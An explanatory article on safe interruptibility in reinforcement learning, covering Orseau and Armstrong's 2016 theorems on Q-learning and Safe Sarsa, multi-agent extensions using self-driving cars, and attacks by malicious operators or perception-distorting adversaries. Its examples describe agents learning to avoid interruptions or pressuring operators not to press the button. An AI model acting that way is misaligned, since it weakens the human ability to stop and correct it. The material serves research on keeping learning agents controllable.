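# Safe interruptibility with several learning agents and with overridden actions

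## Interruptions in reinforcement learning and the 2016 definition of safe interruptibility

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Sometimes a person or a safety system has to step in while the agent is still learning, as when an engineer halts a robot heading for a staircase or a remote pilot takes over a drone. Researchers call it an interruption when another action temporarily replaces the one the agent chose. Interruptions complicate learning because the agent keeps gathering experience during them. It may learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward, or to seek them if they increase it.

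*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced safe interruptibility, a formal property that excludes both outcomes in the long run. An agent has this property if, despite interruptions during learning, it converges to the policy that is optimal if no interruption ever occurs again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has the property. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, lacks it but gains it when one term is changed. Their proof uses off-policy learning, in which an agent learns the value of one way of behaving from data produced by another.

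*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) extended the idea to several agents that learn at once, and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended it to any setting in which the executed action differs from the chosen one. All this work concerns the conditions under which off-policy learning makes an agent indifferent to interruption, so that its learned preferences do not depend on whether, where or how often someone interrupts it. The 2016 theorems state these conditions precisely for one class of problems.

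### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and walking outside earns 0. Carrying a box in earns 1, because the owner cares more about the boxes outside.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes reinforcement learning problems using three signals that pass between an agent and its environment: the state (in the example, whether the robot is inside or outside), the action (sort, go out or carry) and the reward, a single number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

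The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. It maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less later rewards count. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 2 when γ = 0.5 and 10 when γ = 0.9.

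Many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action there and then carries on. In a small problem, the agent can keep these estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Once the table is accurate, the agent can behave well by looking up the current state and taking the action with the highest entry, called the greedy action. Until then it has to explore, since a robot that has never gone outside doesn't know how much reward a box brings. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, and reduces ε as learning proceeds.

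It rains half of the time at the warehouse, and when it rains on the robot, a human has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside, which earns the robot nothing. An attempt to carry a box is therefore equally likely to earn 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, even before counting the unrewarded walk outside. Sorting still earns 0.6, so a robot that learns from this experience comes to prefer staying inside.

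The robot has correctly learned the best behaviour for a task in which going outdoors often ends in a shutdown, but nobody meant to set it that task. The owner still wants the boxes carried in, and the rewards still reflect this, but the human's interventions have accidentally changed the robot's preferences. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the interventions looking to the agent like part of the task, when they should count as external to it. They remark in a footnote that the obvious fix, deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

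Orseau and Armstrong assume throughout that the reward function is correct, which makes their problem narrower than what is usually called "corrigibility". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes a corrigible agent as one that recognises that it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it. Interruptibility formalises one part of this. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) describes corrigibility as safe value change and interruptibility as safe policy change. An operator who interrupts an agent temporarily changes what it does but leaves its goals alone. Earlier work dealt with changes to an agent's goals by giving it compensatory rewards that cancelled whatever it stood to gain or lose from the change. Orseau and Armstrong leave the rewards as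 they are and change where the interruption occurs in the model.

### Placing the interruption inside the agent

Their interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩.

The interruption initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal by remote control. The interruption policy π^INT selects the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion. The last part, θ, is a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each time step, that caps the probability of interruption. At step t, an interruption takes effect with probability θₜ · I.

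Let π be the agent's own policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy. The policy that actually runs is a mixture of the two:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here h is the history and a is an action. Suppose an operator has pressed the button, so I = 1, and θₜ = 0.9. On this step the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. On the next step it chooses again at random.

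I and θ give the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy once someone has pressed the button. Both are settings inside the machine that the designers choose. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a separate remark against reading θ as the probability that someone presses the button.

This choice changes what the robot records. In the story of the rain as told above, the intervention is part of the environment. The robot tries to carry a box, is shut down and receives a reward of 0, which counts against carrying boxes. Under the interruption scheme, it is as if the agent itself had decided to follow a different policy for a moment. The recorded action is now "shut down", so the 0 counts against shutting down. The estimate for carrying a box is based only on the occasions when the robot actually carried one, and the reward on those occasions was 1. This requires a learning rule that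 receives the executed action, not the one the agent had picked.

Orseau and Armstrong draw the boundary between agent and environment so that interventions fall outside the task. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, which would include a human hand on a robot's power switch. But they add that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes, which allows Orseau and Armstrong's choice.

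Orseau and Armstrong say that this solves half of the problem. The other half is that interruptions still change the experience from which the agent learns. If the operator stops the robot every time it approaches the loading dock, the robot never learns what it could gain there. Keeping θ below 1 prevents this, because the agent then sometimes gets through each situation without being interrupted. But operators want a button that works, so Orseau and Armstrong also require θ to rise to 1 in the limit. Even with enough exploration, an interrupted agent has a different history from an uninterrupted one, and some algorithms may learn to behave differently because of it.

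### The definition

Because of this last difficulty the definition compares policies on one and the same history. Let the interrupted agent run until step t. Write Vₜ(π′) for the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if some policy π′ takes over at that point and runs without any further interruption. Let π^opt be the optimal policy for the environment when there are no interruptions. A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence θₜ with limit 1 such that, with probability 1,

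lim (t → ∞) [ Vₜ(π^opt) − Vₜ(π) ] = 0

The definition considers an agent that has been interrupted up to some time and will not be interrupted again. It compares the expected reward from following the optimal policy from then on with the expected reward from following the agent's own policy. The difference must approach zero as that time gets later. MIRI's announcement says more simply that the agent should act just as though it will never experience any further interruptions.

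This is the strong version. In a weaker version, only the average of the differences over all steps up to t has to go to zero. This allows for agents that never settle down completely because they must keep exploring now and then. Both futures start from the same point because an agent in a general environment can make mistakes that it cannot undo, and comparing it with a rival that never made them would be unfair.

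The order of the quantifiers allows the designers to choose θ to suit the kind of interruption they expect. But they cannot avoid the problem by setting θ to 0 permanently, because the sequence has to approach 1.

The definition is also weaker than its name suggests in two respects. First, it only concerns behavior in the limit, so a robot that avoids the rain for its first million steps still meets it, provided that the bias eventually fades. Second, it gives the agent no reason to keep its button working, because an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted gains nothing by either disabling the button or maintaining it.

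Safe interruptibility is trivial for an agent that has finished learning. The optimal policy satisfies the definition for any θ, so an engineer could train the robot without interruptions until it reached that policy, then install the button. The property is harder to achieve when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### Why the best interruptible policy fails the test

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy "int-optimal" if it does as well as possible given that people will interrupt the agent. They show with a small example that this is the policy to avoid, even though one might expect a sensible agent to follow it.

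The example has two states, s₁ and s₂, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent starts in s₁, where action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, action a again gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂ and force the agent to take b.

| Policy | Value without interruption | Value with θ ≥ 0.5 |
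|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 2 | below 1.75 |
| Choose b in s₁ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Without interruptions, choosing action a in every state gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in s₁ by choosing action b gives 0.9 at every step, for a return of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the optimal policy is to choose a.

With interruptions switched on, the first step still gives a reward of 1. The second step, in s₂, gives 1 with probability 1 − θ and 0 with probability θ. If no interruptions happened after that, every later step would give 1, and the total would be 1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5, or 2 − θ/2. At θ = 0.5 this is 1.75, and the true value is lower because later interruptions do happen. The policy that stays in s₁ never reaches the state where interruptions occur, so its value remains 1.8.

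An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive thus learns to stay in s₁. State s₂ corresponds to the rainy yard and action b to sorting boxes. Under the definition, this agent falls short of the optimal policy by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, so it fails both the weak and strong versions. A smaller θ would help for a while, but every permitted sequence eventually rises above 0.5.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and one changed term

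Whether a learning algorithm ends up in s₁ or goes on to s₂ depends on what exactly it estimates. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced the algorithm now called Sarsa in 1994. Both keep a table of Q-values and revise one entry after every step. Suppose that the agent was in state s, that action a was executed, and that reward r and a new state s′ followed. With a learning rate α between 0 and 1, the updates are:

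| Algorithm | Update of the entry for (s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ] |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action executed next |

Each rule moves the old estimate a little towards a target, the expression in square brackets. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of future reward. Q-learning uses the highest entry in the new state's row as that estimate, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes there.

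*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual definitions of on-policy and off-policy learning. On-policy methods evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data, while off-policy methods learn about a target policy from data that a different policy generated. Sarsa is on-policy, so it estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy and estimates the value of the greedy policy, even when the agent follows a different one.

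In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption is another way for the agent's behaviour to differ from the policy it is learning. In Q-learning, an interruption changes which actions the agent executes, and therefore how often each entry in the table is updated. It does not change the reward and next state that follow from a given action in a given state, because these depend on the environment. It also does not change the last term of the update, because the maximum is taken over entries in the table, regardless of which action was executed. Interruptions therefore affect how quickly an entry converges, but not the value it converges to.

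In the two-state example, Q-learning learns a value of 2 for action a in s₁ and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so it prefers a however often the operator intervenes in s₂. Each forced b in s₂ helps the agent learn the correct value of b there, 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and leaves the entry for a unchanged.

Sarsa's last term does contain the executed action, and under interruption the interruption policy supplies it. Orseau and Armstrong show that the values then converge to the solution of a different equation:

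Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ θ I(s′) · Q(s′, action from π^INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) · max Q(s′, ·) ]

E is the average over possible next states and over the actions of the interruption policy. The interruption probability θ now appears in the formula for the values. In the two-state example with θ practically at 1, every visit to s₂ ends in a forced b. That action gives no reward and at best returns the agent to s₁, which is worth 1.8, so s₂ is worth at most 0.9. Sarsa's estimate for a in s₁ is then no more than 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, against 1.8 for b, so the agent stays in s₁.

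That result may be surprising, because Sarsa does converge to the optimal policy without interruptions. Its exploratory moves also distort the values, but that distortion fades as exploration fades. The distortion from interruptions instead grows to its full size as θ rises to 1.

The repair, Safe Sarsa, alters only the last term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is drawn from the base policy

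To compute the update, the agent draws a′ from its own base policy, though it may then execute a different action. If the operator intervenes in s′, the forced action no longer affects the estimate for the previous step. The update is now the one ordinary Sarsa would make without interruptions, so the values converge to the same table for any θ, and the agent's uninterrupted behaviour becomes optimal. By Rawat's definition, Safe Sarsa is off-policy with respect to the interrupted behaviour, because it learns the values of the base policy from data generated by a mixture of the base policy and the interruption policy.

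### What the proof requires

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process, and it is "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. There are no traps.
- The agent keeps a table with a separate value for every pair of state and action, and rewards stay within fixed bounds.
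- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have this property. They are large enough in total to correct any initial error, and they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.
- The interrupted agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, and its base policy becomes greedy in the limit.

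For simplicity the proofs also let the initiation function and the interruption policy depend on the current state alone.

Interruptions endanger the last condition in the list. The agent has to explore less and less so that its behaviour becomes greedy, and the operator's button has to work more and more reliably. Both trends leave less data on rarely tried actions. Orseau and Armstrong show that the condition can still hold if neither trend is too fast. Let n be the number of visits to a state so far, and set ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, with constants c and c′ greater than 0 and at most 1. On each visit, each of the m available actions has a probability of at least (1/m) × ε × (1 − θ), which is cc′/(mn). The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, the agent takes every action infinitely often. If θ rose as 1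 − 1/n while ε fell as 1/√n, the sum would be finite and the guarantee would be lost.

Under these schedules, pressing the button does not always interrupt the agent. With c′ = 1, a press in a state the agent has visited 100 times takes effect with probability 0.9 on any given step, and this probability reaches 0.99 only after 10,000 visits. The alternative schedule in the same proposition, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on total time and gives about 0.93 after a million steps. An operator who needs an emergency stop is unlikely to accept these probabilities. Setting θ to 1 from the beginning makes the stop reliable, but then the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may never learn what lies beyond the points where people always intervene. Langlois and Everitt later noted more generally that ε-greedy exploration alone does not guarantee that the agent tries everything once something modifies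 its actions.

The requirement of a finite table is at least as restrictive. A robot with a camera will not see the same image twice, let alone infinitely often, and such systems estimate values with neural networks. Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting as a practical weakness of reinforcement learning in general. The argument about the last term of the update does not depend on a table, but concluding from it that the agent converges to the optimal policy requires one.

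### A universal agent, and three open questions

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for far more capable agents, because some writers had worried that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its expected reward. Their counterexample was an idealised agent, defined by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2011, that no computer could run. It goes through a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a stretch. With more frequent exploration (a probability of about 1/√t at step t instead of 1/t), this agent satisfies the weak version of safe interruptibility in every computable deterministic environment, with θ rising as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Under the original exploration schedule, θ would have to rise as 1 − 1/log(log t), which reaches only 0.62 after a million steps.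 The theorem shows that great capability and safe interruptibility are compatible in principle, but not that they are likely to occur together in an agent built for other purposes.

The paper ends with several open questions, including whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong named policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly according to the reward it collects, as a doubtful case. If such a method scores a policy only by its total reward, including reward collected during interruptions, it has no estimate of the next action's value, so one cannot replace that estimate as in Safe Sarsa.

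They also asked whether θ could rise to 1 faster while keeping some convergence guarantee. A faster rise would shorten the period in which the button is unreliable.

Orseau and Armstrong left open the question of scheduled interruptions, which the agent can foresee, and thought they might need a completely different solution. For example, a robot might be shut off for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or be told in advance when it will be stopped. Indifference is not quite what the operator wants in these cases. The robot should not resist the shutdown, but it should put down any box it is carrying beforehand, and an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to do that.

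## Two self-driving cars: extending the definition to several learners

The 2016 theorems cover one agent that learns alone. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hendrikx and Maurer asked what changes when several agents learn at once and people can interrupt each of them separately.

The example has two self-driving cars on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars keep learning as they drive. They receive a reward for fast progress and a small penalty for getting too close to the vehicle in front, so without interruptions they learn to drive fast and keep a large distance.

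Adam is cautious and often takes over from his car to brake, while Bob never intervenes. Both cars lose reward whenever Adam brakes. But when Bob's car is right behind him, Adam does not brake for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by following too closely, since the penalty for this is smaller than the reward it would lose to Adam's braking. Nobody trained either car to pressure Adam. His brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, even when snow makes the road slippery and he needs to slow down for a bend.

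The paper gives no numbers for this example, but invented ones can show how the preference flips. Suppose Bob's car earns 1 per step for driving fast at a safe distance, 0.2 for crawling behind a braking car and 0.8 for driving fast but too close. If Adam never brakes, keeping a safe distance earns more than following closely. If he brakes half of the time when Bob's car keeps its distance, keeping a distance earns only 0.6 on average, while following closely still earns 0.8. The preference changes once Adam brakes more than a quarter of the time.

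The cars are an illustration. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments, although one peer reviewer asked for a synthetic one. Hendrikx was less definite about how the cars would behave in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a 2017 statement from EPFL, the Swiss university where his three co-authors worked. He said the second car might end up too close to the first or might drive too slowly.

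This example is new because Bob's car learns from interruptions to a different car. Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as an action of the interrupted agent, so that any loss of reward counts against the forced action. This works for Adam's car, which records that it braked. But for Bob's car, that braking is an event on the road, as the rain was for the warehouse robot. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not solve the problem.

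### Why the 2016 definition does not carry over

The setting for several learners is a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to m agents. At each step, all agents observe the state of the whole system and choose their actions simultaneously. These choices form the joint action, which determines the next state and a separate reward for each agent. Every agent has its own Q-table and its own interruption scheme. In the example, the initiation function for Adam's car is 1 when his car is going fast and Bob's car is not too close, and 0 otherwise. The initiation function for Bob's car is always 0.

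The 2016 definition compares an agent's policy with the optimal policy for its environment. In a Markov game, an agent has no optimal policy until the other agents' policies are fixed. For instance, if two cars meet head-on in a lane, keeping left is best for one only if the other also keeps left, and the other car's policy is not fixed because it is still learning.

One could instead require the agents to reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues rejected this because most learning algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even a poor one in a simple game. Convergence proofs for a single agent assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails for each agent in a group because the others change their behaviour as they learn. A definition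 based on the equilibrium a group reaches therefore cannot isolate the effect of interruptions, since the group might never reach one even without them.

### Dynamic safe interruptibility

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore placed their requirement on the individual steps of learning. They call a system dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

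1. **Exploration.** There is a sequence θₜ with limit 1 such that, for every state s, every action a and every time T, there is a later time t > T with sₜ = s and aₜ = a.
2. **Independent updates.** For every agent i, time t, state sₜ, action aₜ and possible table Q,

P(Qⁱₜ₊₁ = Q | Q¹ₜ, …, Qᵐₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qⁱₜ₊₁ = Q | Q¹ₜ, …, Qᵐₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here Qⁱₜ is agent i's table at time t, and θ again caps the probability that an interruption takes effect.

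The exploration condition requires the agents to keep trying every action in every state, even as the buttons become fully reliable. Under the update condition, an observer who already knows all the current tables, the state and the action must not be able to predict any agent's next table better by also learning how likely interruptions are.

If no single update depends on θ, then neither do the fixed points, which are the tables that further learning leaves unchanged on average. Interruptions therefore cannot lead the agents to an equilibrium that would have been impossible without interruptions.

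The same round of peer review raised the question of whether dynamic safe interruptibility implies the 2016 definition, or the reverse. Two simple cases show that neither implies the other. An agent that explores forever but never changes its table meets both conditions of dynamic safe interruptibility, because its next table is always its current one and so does not depend on θ. It generally fails the 2016 definition, because it learns nothing. Conversely, suppose a Q-learning agent adds to every update a small error that is proportional to θ and shrinks to zero over time. The agent still converges to the optimal policy, as the 2016 definition requires, but it fails the newer definition because each update depends on θ. Dynamic safe interruptibility therefore guarantees that interruptions do not distort learning, but not that the agents learn anything useful.

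### Neutral learning rules

El Mhamdi and colleagues defined neutral learning rules to find algorithms that satisfy the update condition. A rule is neutral if its formula does not contain θ and the data it uses do not depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the Q-values are known.

Q-learning is neutral for the same reasons it is safely interruptible for one agent, with the joint action in place of the single action. Given the joint action, the reward and next state do not depend on θ, and the update does not use any agent's next action.

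Ordinary Sarsa is not neutral, because its data also include the next action. Suppose that an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 has just earned a reward of 1, and that the entry it is about to update stands at 5. In the new state, its table gives 10 for driving on and 4 for braking. The operator has pressed the button, and the interruption policy is to brake. Leaving exploration aside, the two algorithms proceed as follows:

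| Algorithm | Next action | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | either | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 5.5 |
| Sarsa | drive on, with probability 1 − θ | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 5.5 |
| Sarsa | brake, with probability θ | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 4.96 |

With the same tables, state and joint action, Sarsa always raises the entry at θ = 0 but lowers it nine times out of ten at θ = 0.9. Safe Sarsa, the corrected version from 2016, is neutral.

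A single agent is dynamically safely interruptible if it uses a neutral rule and explores enough. This result covers the algorithms from 2016, but it leaves open whether a group of such agents is also dynamically safely interruptible, and how much exploration is enough.

### The cost of exploration

El Mhamdi and colleagues consider ε-greedy agents whose exploration rate ε falls to zero. They call a sequence of exploration rates compatible with interruptions if there is a θ under which the agents still try everything infinitely often. Their exploration theorem gives two pairs of schedules. The first sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the time. The second replaces log t with the m-th root of n, where n is the number of visits to the current state.

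The proof considers the worst case, in which operators press every agent's button on every step. A particular joint action may then occur only when all agents escape interruption and explore at the same moment. The probability of this is at least εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ, divided by the number of joint actions. As in the proof for one agent, these probabilities must sum to infinity over time.

The logarithmic schedule passes this test because any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t. The schedule based on visits fails it as printed. Multiplying out its terms gives a probability proportional to 1/n², not the 1/n in the published proof, and the sum of 1/n² is finite. Using the 2m-th root of n would repair the argument, and with one agent this is the square root that Orseau and Armstrong used.

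Even the valid schedule is extremely slow. With c = c′ = 1, ε is about 0.07 and θ about 0.93 at step one million. The table shows what this means for groups of different sizes, before dividing by the number of joint actions:

| Number of agents | Chance that all explore without interruption | Chance that all buttons take effect if pressed together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 190 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 in 36,000 | 0.86 |
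| 3 | 1 in 7 million | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 in 6 × 10²² | 0.47 |

Larger groups therefore explore less and are harder to stop all together. An operator who tries to stop ten cars at once stops all ten less than half the time.

The agents also have to reach every state before they can try anything there. The proof assumes that they explore for 2M consecutive steps without interruption, where M bounds the expected number of steps between any two states. If M is 10, the bound on the probability of such a run for two agents is about (1/36,000)²⁰, or one in 10⁹¹. This is enough for a theorem about infinite time, but it doesn't show how long learning takes.

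El Mhamdi and colleagues defend the slow schedules by arguing that real operators won't try to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. The example partly supports them. Since only Adam intervenes, the chance that both cars explore without interruption at step one million is about 1 in 2,600.

The exploration condition poses a more serious difficulty for cars, because they would have to try every joint action in every state, including sharp braking by Adam's car while Bob's car is right behind it. The theory also assumes that the agents can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a crash that destroys both cars. In the EPFL statement, El Mhamdi said that the method works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but that it couldn't be used without human supervision in the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion.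 He suggested training the system in a simulated city and then installing it in real vehicles with a low exploration rate.

In the same statement, Maurer was more confident, saying that safe interruptibility can work regardless of how complicated the system is and how many robots it contains. The claim is defensible in the limit, since the exploration theorem holds for any finite number of agents, but it does not account for the numbers in the table when applied to robots that anyone could build.

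### Agents that observe every action

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their main positive result for joint action learners. These agents observe what every agent did at each step and keep a separate value for every joint action. Bob's car would have one value for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes.

The theorem states that joint action learners with a neutral learning rule are dynamically safely interruptible if their exploration rates are compatible with interruptions. Compatibility takes care of the exploration condition, so only the update condition remains to be proved. The argument has four steps:

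1. Fix all agents' tables, the state x and the joint action a. An agent's new entry for (x, a) depends on the reward r and next state y that follow. The probability that the entry takes some value q is therefore a sum over all possible pairs of r and y. Each term is the probability that the rule produces q from r and y, multiplied by the probability that r and y occur.
2. The probability that the rule produces q does not depend on θ, because the rule is neutral.
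3. The probability that r and y occur does not depend on θ either. Interruptions can only change which joint action the agents take, and the joint action is already fixed. Everything after that is up to the environment.
4. No term of the sum therefore contains θ. Since each update changes only one entry, the same holds for the agent's whole table.

Observing every action matters in the third step. If Adam brakes more often, Bob's car collects more data on keeping its distance behind a braking car, but the reward in each case stays the same. If Bob's car recorded only its own action, it would average the reward over everything Adam might be doing, and θ would affect that average.

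Joint action learners do not need to know whether anyone has been interrupted. Bob's car must see that Adam's car is braking, but it does not need to know whether Adam or the software pressed the pedal. A brake light would be enough for this one action, though the theorem requires the cars to observe every action precisely. A reviewer pointed out that vehicles of different brands might not exchange information. The published paper therefore says that some shared communication norms would be necessary, and that safe interruptibility may be unachievable for agents that do not communicate.

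The tables also grow quickly as cars are added. If each car chooses among three actions, two cars have nine joint actions per state and ten cars have 59,049. El Mhamdi and colleagues give this growth as a reason why many practical systems use agents that learn only about their own actions.

### Choosing an action from the table

The theorem covers what the agents learn but not how they use it to choose actions. A joint action learner has values for combinations of actions but controls only its own action, so to choose one it needs some assumption about what the others will do.

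In a cooperative task with a single equilibrium, each agent can look for the joint action with the highest value and take its own action from it. With the invented rewards above, and looking only one step ahead, the highest value for Bob's car would be 1, when it keeps its distance and Adam's car drives on. So Bob's car would keep its distance no matter how often Adam brakes.

A car that predicts Adam's behaviour would choose differently. Suppose Bob's car has found, by counting, that Adam brakes half the time when he has room and never when a car is right behind him. It then expects 0.6 from keeping its distance and 0.8 from following closely, so it follows closely. The original problem has returned, even though every entry in the table is correct and independent of θ.

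El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise that predicting other agents' strategies makes action selection depend on interruptions. They propose extending the update condition from the Q-values to every quantity on which a policy depends. Taken literally, this extension is too weak, because the condition treats the joint action as known. When Adam brakes, the count of how often he has braked rises by one regardless of θ, so the count satisfies the condition at every step. But its value after a thousand steps depends heavily on θ. Excluding such predictions would require either independence when only the agent's own action is known or a condition on the prediction's long-run value.

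Another option is to avoid predictions altogether. In the published paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend minimax, which selects the action with the best worst-case outcome, because the other agents' behaviour does not affect this choice. If Bob's car assumed the worst, it would keep its distance, since sudden braking at close range would cause a collision. But minimax treats other agents as opponents, so an agent using it gives up whatever it could gain by relying on them. For agents with conflicting interests, El Mhamdi and colleagues also name two neutral algorithms, Nash-Q and minimax Q-learning, but note that these require each agent to know the others' Q-tables.

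### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The update condition applies once a state and an action have occurred. It does not restrict how often they occur, except that they must never stop occurring. For a single Q-learning agent, this frequency affects only the speed of learning, but with several agents it can determine the outcome.

The two cars that meet in a lane both earn 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise, so keeping left together and keeping right together are both equilibria. Their tables start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. If a safety driver in each car often steers to the right early on, the cars might record 20 successful passes on the right and 5 on the left. The entry for passing on the right is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, and the entry for the left is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. When the cars next choose for themselves, they both choose right, which raises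 that entry further. The interruptions determined which side the cars ended up on, even though every update was exactly the one that uninterrupted cars would have made from the same experience, and keeping right was always a possible outcome.

El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that interruptions cause the agents to update some entries more often than others and can bias the Q-values towards one of several equilibria. The choice of side is harmless in the lane, but the choice of equilibrium would matter more at a bottleneck where one car has to wait for the other, because each equilibrium favours a different car. A car that people often stop could end up always waiting. Dynamic safe interruptibility is therefore not enough, in groups with several equilibria, to meet the informal standard that learned preferences should not depend on how often anyone interrupts the agent.

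### Malicious operators

Adam has braked out of caution, but he could also brake to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. He might brake hard whenever Bob's car keeps a safe distance and drive on whenever it comes too close. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such an operator Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant whose behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. They argue that their definition covers this case because it applies to every initiation function and every interruption policy, including hostile ones.

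The argument is sound for the Q-values of joint action learners. Adam can choose which experiences Bob's car has, but he cannot falsify the reward for a given joint action. He can still exploit the gaps described above, by influencing the cars to learn the equilibrium he prefers or by misleading a car that predicts his behaviour. The exploration condition also assumes that θ stays below 1, so Adam's car sometimes ignores him. If he can hold the brake pedal down himself, the designers' choice of θ no longer limits him.

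*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) considers a different attacker, who distorts what the agent perceives. In its example, an agent moves between several states, and an operator can interrupt it in only one, called y. The best action in y is a, which leads to a state z. In z, action b gives a reward of 16 and leads back to y, while action a gives a reward of −30 and keeps the agent in z. The attacker makes z look like y. An agent that always takes the action it considers best then stays in z forever, repeating a, and the operator cannot interrupt it there. An agent that still picks b with 5% probability on each step returns to y after 20 steps on average.

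This result conflicts with the earlier theorems, which let exploration fade so that the agents end up behaving optimally. Åslund and colleagues show that a designer must trade the probability of following the optimal policy against the probability of escaping from such a trap. They propose that agents never stop exploring, but spread their random choices over many actions and give actions with very bad outcomes a negligible probability. Dynamic safe interruptibility remains one of their five requirements, and permanent exploration makes it easier to achieve. If every action always has some probability of being chosen, θ can rise as 1 − c′/n instead of 1 − c′/√n. With c′ close to 1, a button then works with a probability of about 0.99 after 100 visits to a state, compared with 0.9 on the older schedule.

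Their convergence theorem applies only before the attack begins. They consider one agent with one operator and leave settings with several agents, operators and attackers to future work. They also observe that an attacker could target the operator, for example by changing the music in the car so that the driver wants to go faster. As in Adam's situation, the button would still work, but nobody would press it.

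More recent proposals for groups of agents emphasise the ability to stop them more. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers halt both single actions and whole agents. Because agents can delegate work to one another, it adds that overseers need a reliable record of every process an agent has started elsewhere, and a safe way to resume the work if the interruption proves unwarranted. It cites Orseau and Armstrong here, although their theorems concern what an agent learns from interruptions and assume that the button works.

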